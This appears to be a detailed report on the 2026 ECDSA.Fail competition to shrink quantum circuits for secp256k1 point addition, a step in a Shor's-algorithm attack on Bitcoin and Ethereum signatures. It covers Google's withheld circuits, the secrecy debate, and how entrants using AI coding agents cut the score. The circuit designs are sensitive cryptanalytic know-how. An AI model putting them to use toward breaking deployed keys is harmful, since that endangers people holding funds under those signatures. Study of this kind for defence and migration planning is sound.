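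A program that finds an inverse with Euclid's algorithm usually works on two pairs of numbers at once. It reduces the first pair step by step and applies matching operations to the second, which ends up containing the inverse. Khattar and colleagues' circuit instead reduces the first pair on its own, recording the choices it makes, and then uses the record to apply the matching operations to the second pair. This saves memory because the first pair shrinks as the record grows, so the record can be stored in the qubits that the pair frees.

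The separation also saves multiplications. The operations in the second stage are linear, so multiplying the starting value by some number y multiplies the result by y. If the circuit starts from y instead of 1, it produces y divided by x directly, without finding the inverse of x and then multiplying. The slope in a point addition is a quotient of this kind.

Schrottenloher applied the same approach to whole numbers. In his version, the record takes about 2.36 qubits for each bit of the prime, and the second stage also needs room for two full-length numbers, which brings the total to about 4.36 qubits per bit. For a 256-bit prime this comes to about 1,115 qubits, and a safety margin accounts for most of the remaining 77. Babbush and colleagues had disclosed that their circuits use a similar number, roughly 4.5 qubits per bit. According to Gidney, the two constructions differ in their details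 but share the key ideas.

Much of the saving in gates comes from accepting rare errors. Schrottenloher's Euclidean stage needs 362 rounds on average for 256-bit numbers, and he fixes it at about 400, which is enough for almost all inputs. Litinski's inversion always ran 512 rounds. The secp256k1 prime also helps because it lies just below a power of two, so reducing numbers modulo the prime is easy. Schrottenloher's versions for an arbitrary 256-bit prime use the same number of qubits but about 50% more Toffoli gates.

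The circuits gave correct results on 10,000 random inputs. To save time, Schrottenloher's simulation replaced some arithmetic components with ordinary functions, whereas Google's checker simulated the whole circuit gate by gate. But anyone can inspect Schrottenloher's design, and entrants to ECDSA.Fail soon used it.

### The argument over publishing

Gidney congratulated Schrottenloher in his 1 June post and concluded, "We should just publish openly." He had not expected the secret to survive the year. Circuits for different problems consist of the same adders, multipliers and table lookups, so a group hiding an improvement to one circuit must also hide related work. Google's group had already published the relevant technique, and its members knew that a careful reader of their earlier papers could work out the rest.

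Gidney would have expected the secret to come out soon even without that paper. Announcing a secret result draws attention to it, and because quantum computing is a small field, a little publicity can greatly increase the number of people working on a problem. His example is a challenge on secp256k1 point addition, evidently ECDSA.Fail, which he describes as a direct consequence of Google's paper. A solution is also easier to find when people know it exists. Finally, a public proof identifies the people who know the secret, and in a world with working quantum computers someone might use force to get it from them.

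The computer scientist Scott Aaronson had argued for secrecy in December 2025, in *More on whether useful quantum computing is "imminent"*. He compared research on quantum attacks with research on nuclear fission. In February 1939, Otto Frisch and Lise Meitner explained fission in the journal *Nature*. In March 1940, Frisch and Rudolf Peierls estimated how much uranium-235 a bomb would need and reported the answer only through military channels. Aaronson expected that researchers who estimate the resources needed to break deployed cryptography would also stop publishing at some point.

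On 1 April 2026, in *Quantum computing bombshells that are not April Fools*, Aaronson returned to his comparison between Google's plan and Frisch and Peierls. The cryptography and security experts he most respects disagreed strongly. They told him that decades of experience favoured publication, and that if publication frightened people who still used vulnerable systems, that might be what was needed. Aaronson doubted that secrecy would help much, because other groups now knew that a smaller circuit existed.

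The comparison with fission fits Google's decision only loosely. Frisch and Peierls withheld the number that showed a bomb was feasible, whereas Google published its numbers and withheld the method. A commenter on Aaronson's post objected that the feasibility of a bomb was a real secret in 1940, while everyone in the field already knows that quantum attacks should be possible. The fission example is an argument for withholding the estimates too, but Babbush and colleagues reject that option because defenders need the estimates.

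Whether a detailed circuit would help depends on the attacker. In the NIST discussion, Jeffrey Burdges saw no real concern about disclosure, because a well-funded hacking group could hire people to reproduce the result. His argument is convincing for a state or company that builds its own machine, since circuit design would be a small part of the cost. It is less convincing for someone who gains access to a machine that others have built.

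An open design helps defenders because they can check its resource estimate themselves. Schrottenloher says he published in full so that others could reproduce his work, and he treats Google's arguments as outside the scope of his paper. In April, Ivezic had defended the zero-knowledge proof as responsible disclosure. By June, in *Google's Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved* (Ivezic, 2026), he agreed with Gidney, because security teams could now plan with figures that anyone can verify. Trail of Bits does not judge whether Google was right to withhold the circuits, but notes that published details make a result easier to improve. When the result is an attack, this helps both attackers and defenders.

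The circuits stayed secret for only two months, but they were hard to keep secret because Google had already published the central technique and the person who rebuilt them was one of the few specialists in the subject. A method with no published forerunner might stay hidden for longer. But to serve its purpose, the secrecy would have had to last until Bitcoin and other systems had replaced their signatures, which Babbush and colleagues expect to be a slow process.

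## The challenge opens on 30 May 2026: the task, the score and the checks

Eigen Labs opened ECDSA.Fail two days before Gidney announced that Schrottenloher had rebuilt Google's circuits. The first entrants therefore knew how small a point-addition circuit could be, but had no open design that came close. Eigen Labs launched the competition using Google's checking program, according to The Block's *Researchers halve quantum resource benchmark for key operation in Bitcoin, Ethereum attack* (2026). Google had by then fixed the flaws that Trail of Bits found in the program. Google had to run it inside proof software to keep its circuits secret, but ECDSA.Fail entrants publish theirs, so anyone can check them without a zero-knowledge proof.

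### Organisers and motives

The competition grew out of an experiment with AI agents. In an account relayed by the cryptocurrency news site Coinlive, EigenCloud founder Sreeram Kannan said that two members of his team tried to match Google's result over a weekend. Gautham Anant, an undergraduate, improved existing circuits about twofold. Gajesh Naik, who was 18, then used a cluster of agents to get about 80% of the way to Google's result. Kannan invited other people and their agents to continue. It is unclear what the 80% measures, because the competition's starting circuit was still several times larger than Google's by the competition's score.

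Long and colleagues also treat the competition as a test of a research method they call open autoresearch, in which people and agents work on one measurable problem and publish their improvements for others to build on. Point addition suits this method because a program can score a proposed circuit automatically, while finding the best circuit is hard. Finding the reversible circuit with the fewest Toffoli gates is NP-hard in general, so nobody knows an efficient way to do it.

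The organisers were Naik, Anant and Soubhik Deb of Eigen Labs and Justin Drake of the Ethereum Foundation. Drake co-wrote Google's March paper. Two of his co-authors on that paper, Gidney and Tanuj Khattar of Google, reviewed drafts of the September paper about the competition. Joe Doyle of Trail of Bits, the company that had forged Google's proof, advised on the September paper. Both Doyle and Naik entered circuits in the competition.

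These overlaps gave the competition well-informed critics, including at least one who knew the circuits Google had withheld. They also mean the September paper is not an outside assessment of either the competition or Google's work. The scores depend less on trust in these people, because anyone can download a circuit and run the evaluator.

### The task

An entry must be a circuit that adds two points on the curve secp256k1. The accumulator, R, is stored in two 256-qubit registers, one for each coordinate. The addend, A, has ordinary numbers as coordinates. The circuit must replace R with R + A in the same 512 qubits, and it must work for any A, not just one the designer chose beforehand.

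A consists of ordinary bits, so the machine's control electronics can read them during the computation and skip operations they make unnecessary. For example, to multiply a quantum number by a classical one, the circuit adds a shifted copy of the quantum number for each 1 in the classical number and does nothing for each 0. In an attack with table lookups, the addend is in superposition and the electronics can't read it, so the circuit has to include the operations for every bit. Some savings that lower a competition score therefore don't carry over to the full attack.

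In the bit-by-bit form of the attack, the circuit adds a point only if a particular bit of u or v is 1. The task also omits this control, so a competition circuit always adds the point. Long and colleagues note that designers can restore the control with standard techniques.

The addition formulas don't work if either point is the point at infinity, or if the two points are equal or mirror images of each other, so the evaluator skips such pairs. Another exception, R = −2A, comes from the second division, which the circuit needs to clear the slope. On the small curve modulo 17, let A be (1, 5) and R be (2, 7), which is −2A. The slope is 2 and the sum is (1, 12), the mirror image of A. Because the sum and A have the same x-coordinate, the second formula for the slope would divide by zero.

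A random pair from the nine multiples of (1, 5) would often have this problem. On secp256k1, the chance is about 1 in 10^77. The evaluator doesn't check for this case, and Long and colleagues don't claim that the circuits handle it correctly.

### The score

The score is Q × T, where Q is the largest number of logical qubits in use at any moment and T is the average number of Toffoli gates executed over the test inputs. Q includes the 512 qubits that hold the point. T is an average because the number of gates executed depends on the bits of the addend and on chance, since the measurements that clear scratch qubits need a correction only half the time. The evaluator also counts as one Toffoli gate a similar gate that flips the sign of a weight instead of a bit.

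The competition's baseline circuit used 2,715 logical qubits and 3,960,753 Toffoli gates, which gives

2,715 × 3,960,753 = 10,753,444,395,

or about 10.75 billion. By the same measure, Litinski's point addition of 2023 comes to roughly 23 billion, and Google's two circuits come to 3.17 and 2.99 billion. The entrants thus started with less than half of Litinski's figure and about 3.6 times Google's lower one.

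At the baseline, removing one qubit improved the score as much as removing about 1,460 Toffoli gates. Removing a gate that the circuit regularly executes lowers T wherever the gate is, but freeing a qubit lowers Q only at the point where the circuit uses the most qubits. To lower Q, a designer must find that peak, and reducing it may leave another stage of the circuit as the new peak.

The score does not depend on depth (the number of successive layers of gates) or on how many gates can run in parallel, so the speed of the 2020 design by Häner and colleagues would not have improved its score. The score also excludes simpler gates, data movement, memory access and error correction.

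Entrants can lower the score while raising either Q or T, provided the other falls by a larger factor. Designers often save qubits by recomputing intermediate values instead of storing them, which takes more gates. Ivezic (2026), in *Why the Quantum Attack on ECC Keeps Getting Cheaper*, points out that this makes the hardware harder to build in one respect, because the machine must run for longer without a failure. He counts continuous operation among the capabilities furthest from demonstration. Two circuits with the same score can therefore place quite different demands on hardware. Long and colleagues describe the product as a benchmark, not an estimate of a physical machine.

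### Three checks on an ordinary computer

A circuit must pass three checks on every test input. The evaluator checks that the output is the correct sum, that every scratch qubit has returned to zero, and that the circuit has left no unwanted change of sign, or phase, on the weight of any branch.

The check on the output catches errors in the arithmetic. The other two catch circuits that get every sum right but spoil the interference on which Shor's algorithm depends, for example because the designer saved gates by leaving old values in the scratch qubits or by omitting the corrections that follow a measurement. Ivezic credits these rules with making the leaderboard believable. (He also mentions a test that runs the circuit and then its inverse, but Long and colleagues describe a single forward run.)

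An ordinary computer can run these checks because the evaluator accepts only what Babbush and colleagues call kickmix circuits. In general, describing the state of 2,715 qubits takes up to 2^2715 weights, a number with 818 digits. In a kickmix circuit, some gates, including the Toffoli gate, turn one string of bits into another, while others change only the sign of the string's weight. The circuit may also clear a scratch qubit by measuring it, which can flip the sign too. An input that starts as a single string of bits therefore never spreads out into a large superposition, and the simulator can follow it gate by gate, much as it would follow an ordinary program.

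For each measurement, the simulator picks one of the two possible results at random. One of these results flips the sign, but only if the scratch qubit held 1, and the circuit must then flip it back. If a designer forgets this correction for a scratch qubit that holds 1 on half of all inputs, the sign will be wrong in about a quarter of the tests, and the circuit has practically no chance of passing thousands of them.

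The tests run the circuit on one string of bits at a time, although the real attack would run it on a superposition, which is a weighted combination of strings. Testing single strings is valid because quantum gates act on each string in a superposition and add up the weighted results. If a circuit turns each string into the right sum, leaves the scratch qubits clean and keeps the sign unchanged, it does the same for any superposition of those strings.

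To keep testing this easy, the challenge restricts the gates entrants can use. The Hadamard gate, which turns a definite 0 or 1 into an equal superposition of both, is allowed only as part of a measurement that immediately destroys the superposition. Toffoli and Hadamard gates together can express any quantum computation, so if entrants could use both freely, no known method could check every such circuit efficiently on an ordinary computer. Point addition is ordinary arithmetic and can still be done under this restriction, but designs that would use superpositions as a tool within that arithmetic are excluded.

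### The search for a favourable test set

Like Google's checker, the evaluator derives 9,024 test inputs from the circuit. It feeds the full list of operations into SHAKE256, a hash function that can produce output of any length, and uses the result to choose random multiples of G.

Entrants can run the evaluator on their own computers as often as they like, and they can change a circuit without affecting what it computes. Flipping a qubit twice, for instance, leaves the qubit as it was but changes the hash, and so changes the test inputs. The competition's software reserves a group of these self-cancelling operations at the end of the circuit, with enough variations to encode 48 bits. Each circuit therefore has 2^48, or about 281 trillion, possible test sets, and an entrant can search them for a favourable one.

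A favourable test set can help an entrant in two ways. T is an average over the test inputs, so some sets give a slightly lower T for the same circuit. More importantly, a circuit that gives wrong answers on a few inputs can pass if the test set misses them. Allowing such errors can let designers use fewer gates, for example by cutting off a carry that rarely travels far.

If a circuit is wrong on a fraction ε of inputs, the chance that it makes no errors on a test set is (1 − ε)^9024. The table gives this chance for some values of ε.

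| Error rate of the circuit | Share of test sets without an error |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1 in 2.5 |
| 0.1% | 1 in 8,300 |
| 0.2% | 1 in 70 million |
| 0.37% | about 1 in 2^48 |
| 1% | about 1 in 2^131 |

If a circuit has an error rate of 1%, even someone who tries all 2^48 sets will almost certainly not find a clean one. An exhaustive search would typically find a clean set only for error rates up to about 0.37%. Long and colleagues later measured an error rate of 0.192% for the leading circuit at the data cutoff, which means it would pass on roughly one set in 34 million. A perfect result on 9,024 tests is therefore good evidence that a circuit's error rate is well below 1%, but not that the circuit is always right.

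Errors this small would do little to hinder an attack, because Shor's algorithm tolerates a few wrong branches. Even at 0.37% per addition, the errors from 28 additions would add up to about 10%, and an attacker who got a wrong key could run the computation again.

The search does more damage to the fairness of the competition, because an entrant with more computing power can get a lower score without a better circuit. Long and colleagues examined the source code of 400 entries accepted and scored up to 18 July. In 19 of them (4.8%), the main change was a new test set. About half of the entries they audited combined a new test set with a change to the circuit. Ivezic's claim that the benchmark rejects accounting tricks is therefore too generous. To see how much of the progress was real, Long and colleagues also tested a sample of the circuits on the same random inputs, which no entrant had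 chosen.

### The leaderboard and its tracks

Anyone with access to the public code repository can enter. The early GitHub page of ecdsafail describes the project as "a collaborative effort to build the leanest circuit that breaks ECDSA", although an entry performs only one step of the attack. Entrants usually start from an existing circuit, change it by hand or with an agent, and test it with the evaluator, which they can't alter, before they submit it. When an entry improves on the record, the leaderboard publishes its score, its source code, the entrant's name and the AI model the entrant reports using.

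Because work is published during the contest, entrants can adopt a rival's new idea as soon as it appears, or start again from someone else's circuit when they are stuck. Long and colleagues compare this with the puzzle game *Opus Magnum*, whose players keep a public record of the best solutions by several measures. ECDSA.Fail adds AI agents, a scientific problem and notes on failed attempts, which can save others from repeating them.

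By the data cutoff, the competition had received 826 submissions. It accepted 412 and rejected 253, and the other 161 failed. These numbers don't show how often an idea worked, because entrants tried and discarded many circuits without submitting them.

Besides the main ranking by Q × T, the competition has a track for the fewest qubits and another for the fewest Toffoli gates. These tracks are useful because circuits with similar scores can require different machines. The scores of Google's two circuits differ by only 6%, but a machine with 1,300 logical qubits could run only the low-qubit one. The separate tracks also encourage work on designs that the main ranking would discourage, such as a new architecture that saves qubits but needs too many gates at first.

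Together, the tracks trace a Pareto frontier, the set of circuits that nobody has improved on one measure without making the other worse. In the low-qubit track, an entrant may add millions of gates to save a single qubit.

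## From 10.75 billion to 1.496 billion, June and July 2026

At the data cutoff on 26 July 2026, the leading circuit in the main ranking used 1,151 logical qubits and an average of 1,299,453 Toffoli gates. Its score was about 1.496 billion, compared with 10.75 billion for the baseline. The qubit count had fallen by 58% and the gate count by 67%, which together lowered the score by 86%.

The score fell in a few large drops separated by long stretches of small gains. Long and colleagues split the eight weeks into three periods by how the leading circuit performed division.

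| Period | Logical qubits | Method of division | Main source of savings |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2,715 to 2,002 | Euclid's algorithm with a stored history | Tighter use of scratch qubits |
| Second | 2,002 to 1,168 | Recorded decisions, replayed later | A compressed record in place of the history |
| Third | 1,167 to 1,151 | The same, in larger steps | Shorter record, cheaper arithmetic, addend loaded only when needed |

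### The first period: a stored history

The baseline circuit found inverses with Kaliski's algorithm, a version of Euclid's algorithm that uses halving and subtraction and that Roetteler and colleagues had used in 2017. The algorithm updates a shrinking pair of numbers and a growing pair together, so the circuit has to store both pairs, along with a record of which case applied at each step.

In the first period, entrants kept this method but reduced the memory it needed. They packed small values into shared scratch qubits, recomputed some values instead of storing them, and cleared others sooner. These changes saved 713 qubits, about a quarter of the total, but progress then stalled at around 2,002 qubits.

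*Space-Efficient Quantum Algorithm for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms with Resource Estimation* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) helps to explain why. It counts about seven qubits per bit of the prime for inversion in the main designs of 2017 and 2020, or 1,792 qubits for a 256-bit prime. The point's other coordinate takes another 256, for a total of 2,048. The entrants were already slightly below that, so they probably had little left to gain without changing how they did division.

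### The second period: record and replay

Entrants adopted a different method from outside the competition, the record-and-replay method of Khattar and colleagues. They took it from the open circuits that Schrottenloher published a few days after the competition opened. The circuit records its decisions as it reduces the shrinking pair, then replays them on the other pair.

*Efficient Record-and-Replay Arithmetic for Quantum Elliptic-Curve Point Addition* (Long, Pender and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper on the competition's circuits, illustrates the method with the inverse of 5 modulo 13. The first stage starts from the pair (13, 5). If the second number is even, the circuit halves it. If it is odd, the circuit puts the smaller number first, subtracts it from the other and halves the result. Since 5 is odd, the first step subtracts it from 13 and halves the remaining 8, which gives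 (5, 4). The next pairs are (5, 2), (5, 1), (1, 2), (1, 1) and finally (1, 0). The record has one entry for each of the six steps, showing whether the circuit subtracted and whether it first swapped the numbers.

The second stage starts from (0, 1) and repeats the same swaps, subtractions and halvings modulo 13, where halving means multiplying by 7, the inverse of 2. The pair becomes (1, 6), (1, 3), (1, 8), (8, 3), (8, 8) and finally (8, 0). The remaining 8 is the inverse of 5, because 5 × 8 = 40 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 13. If the second stage starts from (0, 2), it ends at (3, 0), and 3 is 2 divided by 5 modulo 13. A point addition also has to multiply by the slope, which the circuit does by running the second stage backwards.

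The first pair reaches (1, 0) in every branch of the superposition before the second pair needs its full length, so the two pairs never take up their full space at the same time. The circuit then clears the record by running the first stage backwards.

Replacing the stored history in this way cut the leading circuit from 2,002 to 1,168 qubits, the largest drop of the three periods. By the end of the second period, the entrants' circuit used seven fewer qubits than Google's low-qubit circuit.

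The next obstacle was the memory used for the addend. The 1,168-qubit circuit copied the addend's classical coordinates into qubits to do arithmetic with them, and these copies were among the largest uses of memory at the circuit's peak.

### The third period: larger steps and a shorter record

A rebuilt circuit, based on Trail of Bits' open set of point-addition circuits, TrailMix, removed this obstacle by copying the addend's coordinates into qubits only during stages that had memory to spare. Its first version used 1,167 qubits, just one fewer than before, but the addend no longer prevented further savings.

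The rebuilt circuit also combined steps of Euclid's algorithm into larger ones. In the example with 13 and 5, the first step produces (5, 4), and the second only halves the 4. The new method, Jump-2, does this second halving in the first step, going directly from (13, 5) to (5, 2). Comparing, swapping and subtracting long numbers takes many gates, so fewer steps make the circuit smaller. Schrottenloher's first stage has about 400 steps, while the competition's circuit at the cutoff has 261 larger steps.

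A few inputs need more than the fixed number of steps. Long and colleagues tested ten million inputs, and about 1 in 3,500 did not finish within 258 steps. Allowing 261 steps, about 1% more, cut these failures by nine-tenths, to about 1 in 35,000.

A larger step involves more decisions, which would normally lengthen the record. For each step, the record must show whether the circuit halved a second time, whether it subtracted, and whether it swapped the numbers first. Storing these three yes-or-no answers separately takes three qubits per step, or 783 for 261 steps.

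Three yes-or-no answers have eight combinations, but only five can occur here. If there is no second halving, the number is already odd, so a subtraction must follow, with or without a swap. If there is a second halving, the circuit may subtract with a swap, subtract without one, or not subtract at all. Three successive steps therefore have 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 possible outcomes. Seven qubits can represent 128 values, so they can store the outcomes of three steps, which would otherwise need nine qubits.

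This packing shortens the record from 783 to 609 qubits. The first step has its own two-qubit code, 86 groups of three steps take seven qubits each, and the last two steps share five. The circuit packs each group as soon as it is complete and later unpacks one group at a time, so it never needs room for the full unpacked record. The packing loses no information and introduces no errors.

The record still takes up more than half of the circuit's memory, at 609 of 1,151 qubits. During the replay, the circuit also holds two full-length numbers, which take 512 qubits. Together, the record and these numbers use 1,121 qubits.

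### Squaring and many small changes

Point addition also requires the square of the slope, a 256-bit number. The competition's circuit calculates it with Karatsuba's method, a classical technique that splits a long number into two halves and replaces one long square with three short ones and some additions and subtractions. To square 34, for example, one can square 3, 4 and their sum, 7, to get 9, 16 and 49. Subtracting 9 and 16 from 49 leaves 24, which is twice the product of 3 and 4. The answer is then 900 + 240 + 16 = 1,156.

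Squaring a 256-bit number directly requires 32,640 products of two different bits, even if the circuit computes each product only once. Karatsuba's method reduces this to 24,512, or 24.9% fewer. The difference of 8,128 products is small in a circuit with 1.3 million gates, although each product also has to be added to a total. The method also uses less memory, because the circuit never holds the full 512-bit square. It subtracts each short square from the coordinate it is updating, then clears that square before starting the next.

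Most entries made smaller changes than these. Long and colleagues also classified each of the 400 accepted entries in their audit by its main change. In 244 (61%), the entrant removed or shortened operations that rarely or never affected the result. Comparisons are a typical case, because the leading bits usually show which of two long numbers is larger. Another 50 entries made better use of scratch qubits. Only seven mainly changed how the circuit encoded its data, and two replaced one algorithm with another.

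These numbers show how often entrants made each kind of change, but not how much it lowered the score. Long and colleagues associate some of the rare structural changes, including Jump-2, with disproportionately large drops. Entrants then made smaller improvements that the new design had made possible.

Some of the small changes apply only to the competition's version of the task. The main change in 19 entries was to use values available to the control electronics in advance, such as the bits of the addend. One large circuit skipped the operations for bits equal to zero, which reduced its average Toffoli gate count from 55.3 million to 54.5 million.

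Other changes made the circuit less reliable by removing operations that are needed only on rare inputs. To see whether this loss of reliability explained the falling score, Long and colleagues ran 42 accepted circuits, spread over the competition up to 20 July, on the same 50,000 random inputs. They divided each score by the fraction of correct answers, which gives the average work per success if one can repeat a failed addition. The adjusted scores stayed close to the originals, and for the circuit at the cutoff the score rose only from 1.496 to 1.499 billion.

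When Long and colleagues allowed for errors adding up over the 28 additions of a full attack, some of the smaller improvements shrank or reversed. A rough measure for the whole attack, its qubits multiplied by its gates, still fell from about 320 billion to about 50 billion. The fall in the score therefore mostly reflects smaller circuits, but not every new record was a better circuit for an attack.

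### How much of the fall was catching up

The 86% reduction is measured from a baseline that was well behind published work. The score fell by 9.26 billion in total, and 84% of that fall only brought it level with Google's low-gate circuit, which scored 2.99 billion. The entrants reduced the score by a factor of 3.6 to match Google's circuit and then halved it.

The table compares the score at the cutoff with the baseline and three circuits from outside the competition.

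| Circuit | Product of qubits and gates | Reduction to reach 1.496 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Competition baseline | 10.75 billion | 86% |
| Google, low-gate | 2.99 billion | 50% |
| Schrottenloher, low-gate | 2.70 billion | 45% |
| TrailMix, jump-lowqubit | 2.44 billion | 39% |

TrailMix's circuit is the closest comparison because it also has a fixed, classically known addend, while the other two outside circuits do the harder task with table lookups. It uses 1,169 qubits and about 2.09 million gates. The competition's circuit at the cutoff has only 18 fewer qubits but 38% fewer gates. Compared with Google's low-qubit circuit, it has 2% fewer qubits and about half as many gates. Once the entrants had caught up, most of their progress came from reducing the number of gates.

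The reduction relative to Google is 50% partly because Long and colleagues chose as their cutoff the first accepted entry that scored less than half of Google's low-gate product. That entry passed the mark by 0.04%, and later entries lowered the score further.

### The search for the fewest qubits

A separate group of circuits was designed to use as few qubits as possible, regardless of gate count. These circuits keep no record of decisions, because a 609-qubit record would take up too much space. They calculate both pairs of numbers together, as older methods do, but store them much more compactly.

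The basic idea is register sharing, which Proos and Zalka proposed in 2003. By their formulas, the two pairs take 4n qubits for an n-bit prime when stored separately and 2n + 8√n when they share registers. For a 256-bit prime, sharing reduces the count from 1,024 qubits to 640. TrailMix included a working circuit based on their approach that uses 1,050 qubits and about 32.3 million Toffoli gates for one point addition.

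The competition's first circuit with fewer than 1,000 qubits was developed from this one. It used 980 qubits and 28.8 million gates, fewer of each than TrailMix. The savings came from tighter limits on how large the numbers could become at each step, smaller counters, and the removal of a separate register for a coordinate of the addend. Reducing the number of qubits further took more gates, and a 947-qubit circuit used 61.9 million.

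The next large reduction drew on the April 2026 paper by Luo and colleagues. Proos and Zalka had relied on a safety margin between the two numbers in a shared register. Luo and colleagues instead store the numbers' lengths in small extra registers, which the circuit uses to locate each number, so the boundary can move separately in every branch. This method is exact, and the extra memory grows with the logarithm of n instead of its square root.

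With this method, Luo and colleagues estimate that a full attack on a 256-bit key needs 1,333 logical qubits, compared with 2,124 for the smallest circuit of Häner and colleagues. But the method uses many gates, because the number's position is in superposition and every shift, comparison and subtraction has to work for all possible positions. The leading term of their formula for one inversion, 204n² log₂ n, comes to about 107 million Toffoli gates at 256 bits. Litinski's formulas give about 1.7 million.

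Entrants built this storage scheme into the competition's circuit. The change cut the circuit's qubits by about a tenth, from 947 to 851, but multiplied its average number of gates by 7.5, from 61.9 million to 464.5 million.

Further changes brought the circuit down to 825 qubits by the cutoff. Two shared registers of 259 qubits each together hold both pairs of numbers and the quotient of the current division. Another 257 qubits hold the point's other coordinate, 37 hold lengths and other bookkeeping data, and 13 provide temporary workspace. When part of a register is idle, the circuit borrows its qubits for another calculation and restores them before they are needed again. The last qubit removed had stored one bit of a counter for the quotient's length. The circuit now reconstructs that bit's effect wherever it matters.

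The same research group also kept improving its method. Long and colleagues cite the group's July paper, *Quantum Algorithm for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms with Space-Efficient Point Addition* (2026), for a figure of 835 qubits, ten more than the competition's circuit used at the cutoff.

Entrants gave up the exactness of Luo and colleagues' original design. They set some of the competition circuit's size limits by observing the test inputs, without proving that the limits hold for every input. The only reported evidence for the 825-qubit circuit is the evaluator's 9,024 tests, whereas Long and colleagues also tested the 1,151-qubit circuit on 100,000 independent inputs.

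### The price of each qubit saved

The next table shows selected circuits that no other competition circuit had beaten on both measures by the cutoff. The last column gives the average number of gates added per qubit saved, compared with the row above.

| Logical qubits | Toffoli gates | Product | Gates added per qubit saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,158 | 1.293 million | 1.497 billion | – |
| 1,151 | 1.299 million | 1.496 billion | about 970 |
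| 1,133 | 1.461 million | 1.655 billion | about 8,900 |
| 980 | 28.8 million | 28.3 billion | about 180,000 |
| 948 | 54.8 million | 51.9 billion | about 810,000 |
| 828 | 448 million | 371 billion | about 3.3 million |
| 825 | 489 million | 404 billion | about 13.7 million |

The first two of these circuits were official records. Long and colleagues took the others from public branches and notes and counted only those that had passed all 9,024 tests.

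At 1,151 qubits, removing one more qubit lowers the score only if it adds fewer than about 1,130 gates. The change from 1,158 to 1,151 qubits lowered the score slightly, but every later qubit reduction in the table raised it. The 825-qubit circuit has 28% fewer qubits than the leading circuit in the main ranking but 376 times as many gates, so its score is 270 times as high.

The 825-qubit circuit needs many more operations partly because most of the remaining memory is hard to remove. Both circuits use 512 qubits for the point itself, which leaves 639 working qubits in the 1,151-qubit circuit and 313 in the 825-qubit one. Reducing the total by 28% therefore meant halving the working memory. With so little room, the circuit has to recompute values it would otherwise keep, and much of its arithmetic operates on numbers whose position varies from branch to branch.

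Neighbouring rows in the table can have very different designs, so the averages do not show how many gates are added by removing one particular qubit. The circuits with 1,133 qubits or more use record and replay, while those with 980 or fewer use shared registers. The jump in gates between the two groups may therefore reflect the designs that entrants happened to develop, and Long and colleagues do not regard it as evidence of a fundamental limit. Even within one design, the gate count did not rise steadily as qubits were removed. It fell slightly between 851 and 828 qubits, from 464.5 million to 448.1 million.

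How much an attacker gains by saving a qubit depends on how fast the machine runs. If the 825-qubit circuit could be adapted to table lookups without extra gates, 28 additions would take about 13.7 billion Toffoli gates. At the 15 microseconds per gate that Google's group assumes for superconducting hardware, the computation would take about 57 hours, compared with 23 minutes for Google's low-qubit circuit. On the smaller neutral-atom machines of Cain and colleagues, which need roughly a quarter of a second per gate, it would take more than a century.

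Small savings in qubits are easier to justify. The 1,133-qubit circuit uses 18 fewer qubits than the leader but 12% more gates, so it would lengthen an attack only slightly. Long and colleagues suggest that such circuits may be more relevant if early machines are short of logical qubits but can run for long enough.

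## What the agents did and what people did

The agents behind these circuits were general-purpose products such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which programmers also use for ordinary software. Participants generally used them without training a model for the task. Long and colleagues studied the prompts, scripts, experiment logs and discussions that participants shared. They found that several working habits recurred among the successful teams, although no team had all of them.

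### Long runs and narrow assignments

An agent working on a circuit repeats the same cycle. It picks a published circuit to start from, proposes a change, writes the code, measures the effect on qubits and gates, and runs some quick tests. Only circuits that pass these tests go to the full evaluator. Claude Code and Codex both have a feature that keeps an agent working towards a goal through many cycles with little supervision. Participants added checkpoints at which the agent had to assess whether it was still finding anything new. If it wasn't, the participants gave it more information, moved it to a different kind of circuit or ended the run.

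A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and on a long run, text from earlier attempts fills that space. Participants therefore divided the work among agents, usually in one of two ways. Some had research agents try ideas in quick tests and pass the promising ones to an engineering agent, which turned them into clean code. Others used a coordinating agent that gave each worker agent one hypothesis to test, one question to look up or one failure to explain. Each worker started without the project's history, returned a short conclusion and had its own copy of the code, so a failed experiment couldn't damage the working circuit.

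Participants had their agents use written notes in place of memory, recording each experiment's idea, its measurements, how it failed and the assumptions behind it. The assumptions were useful because a change that fails in one circuit may work after someone redesigns another part. Participants also kept "skills", written instructions for recurring jobs such as finding out why a circuit leaves a scratch qubit uncleared, and updated them as they learned more. Some assigned agents to watch the leaderboard and work out which change in a rival's code had lowered the score. An entry's title was often a poor guide to this.

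Agents from different model families, including GPT, Claude, Grok, GLM and Kimi, sometimes reviewed each other's conclusions, because different models are less likely to overlook the same mistake. Careful teams accepted an improvement only after a second agent had reproduced it in a separate copy of the code.

People mostly left the coding to the agents. They decided whether to aim for a low score or for few qubits, divided up the computing power, supplied specialist knowledge and judged whether a lower score meant a better circuit or only a luckier test set. They also decided when to accept worse results for a while. A new design usually scores badly until someone has tuned it, so an agent that keeps only improvements will discard it. Some participants told their agents to rebuild a whole component and ignore the score and even failed tests until they finished.

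### A log from far behind the leaders

In June 2026, foxhop, a programmer far from the top of the leaderboard, published a detailed working log, *secp256k1 Point-Addition Challenge*. The log names an agent, blackops, alongside the human author. They ran their search on several machines with graphics cards. After about thirty numbered rounds of experiments, they had a circuit with 4,886 qubits and 16.2 million Toffoli gates. Its score was about 40 times the leading score of 8 June.

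Much of the log is about circuits that passed checks they should have failed. To check a circuit, foxhop ran it on two simulators, one on an ordinary processor and one on a graphics card, and compared the results. One circuit passed because both simulators gave the same results, even though an overly aggressive setting had broken its arithmetic. A separate test on small numbers with known answers showed that the circuit was returning zero and failing to clear its scratch qubits.

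The same weakness then hid a second error. Foxhop had been shortening the inversion by running fewer rounds. In one small version of the circuit, 15 rounds gave the right answer, 16 and 17 gave wrong ones, and 18 gave the right one again. Foxhop withdrew the earlier results and copied the number of rounds from the leading public circuit. The competition's evaluator would have caught both errors because it compares every output with the correct sum. An agent that relies on its own quicker checks, however, can spend a long time improving a circuit that doesn't work.

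Foxhop also compared six designs at three small sizes. Their order by gate count was the same at each size, so foxhop concluded that a small test was enough to pick the best design. But small tests didn't reveal some large increases in the number of qubits. One change passed at four small sizes but was unusable at 256 bits, because every call reserved new scratch qubits that the circuit never reused.

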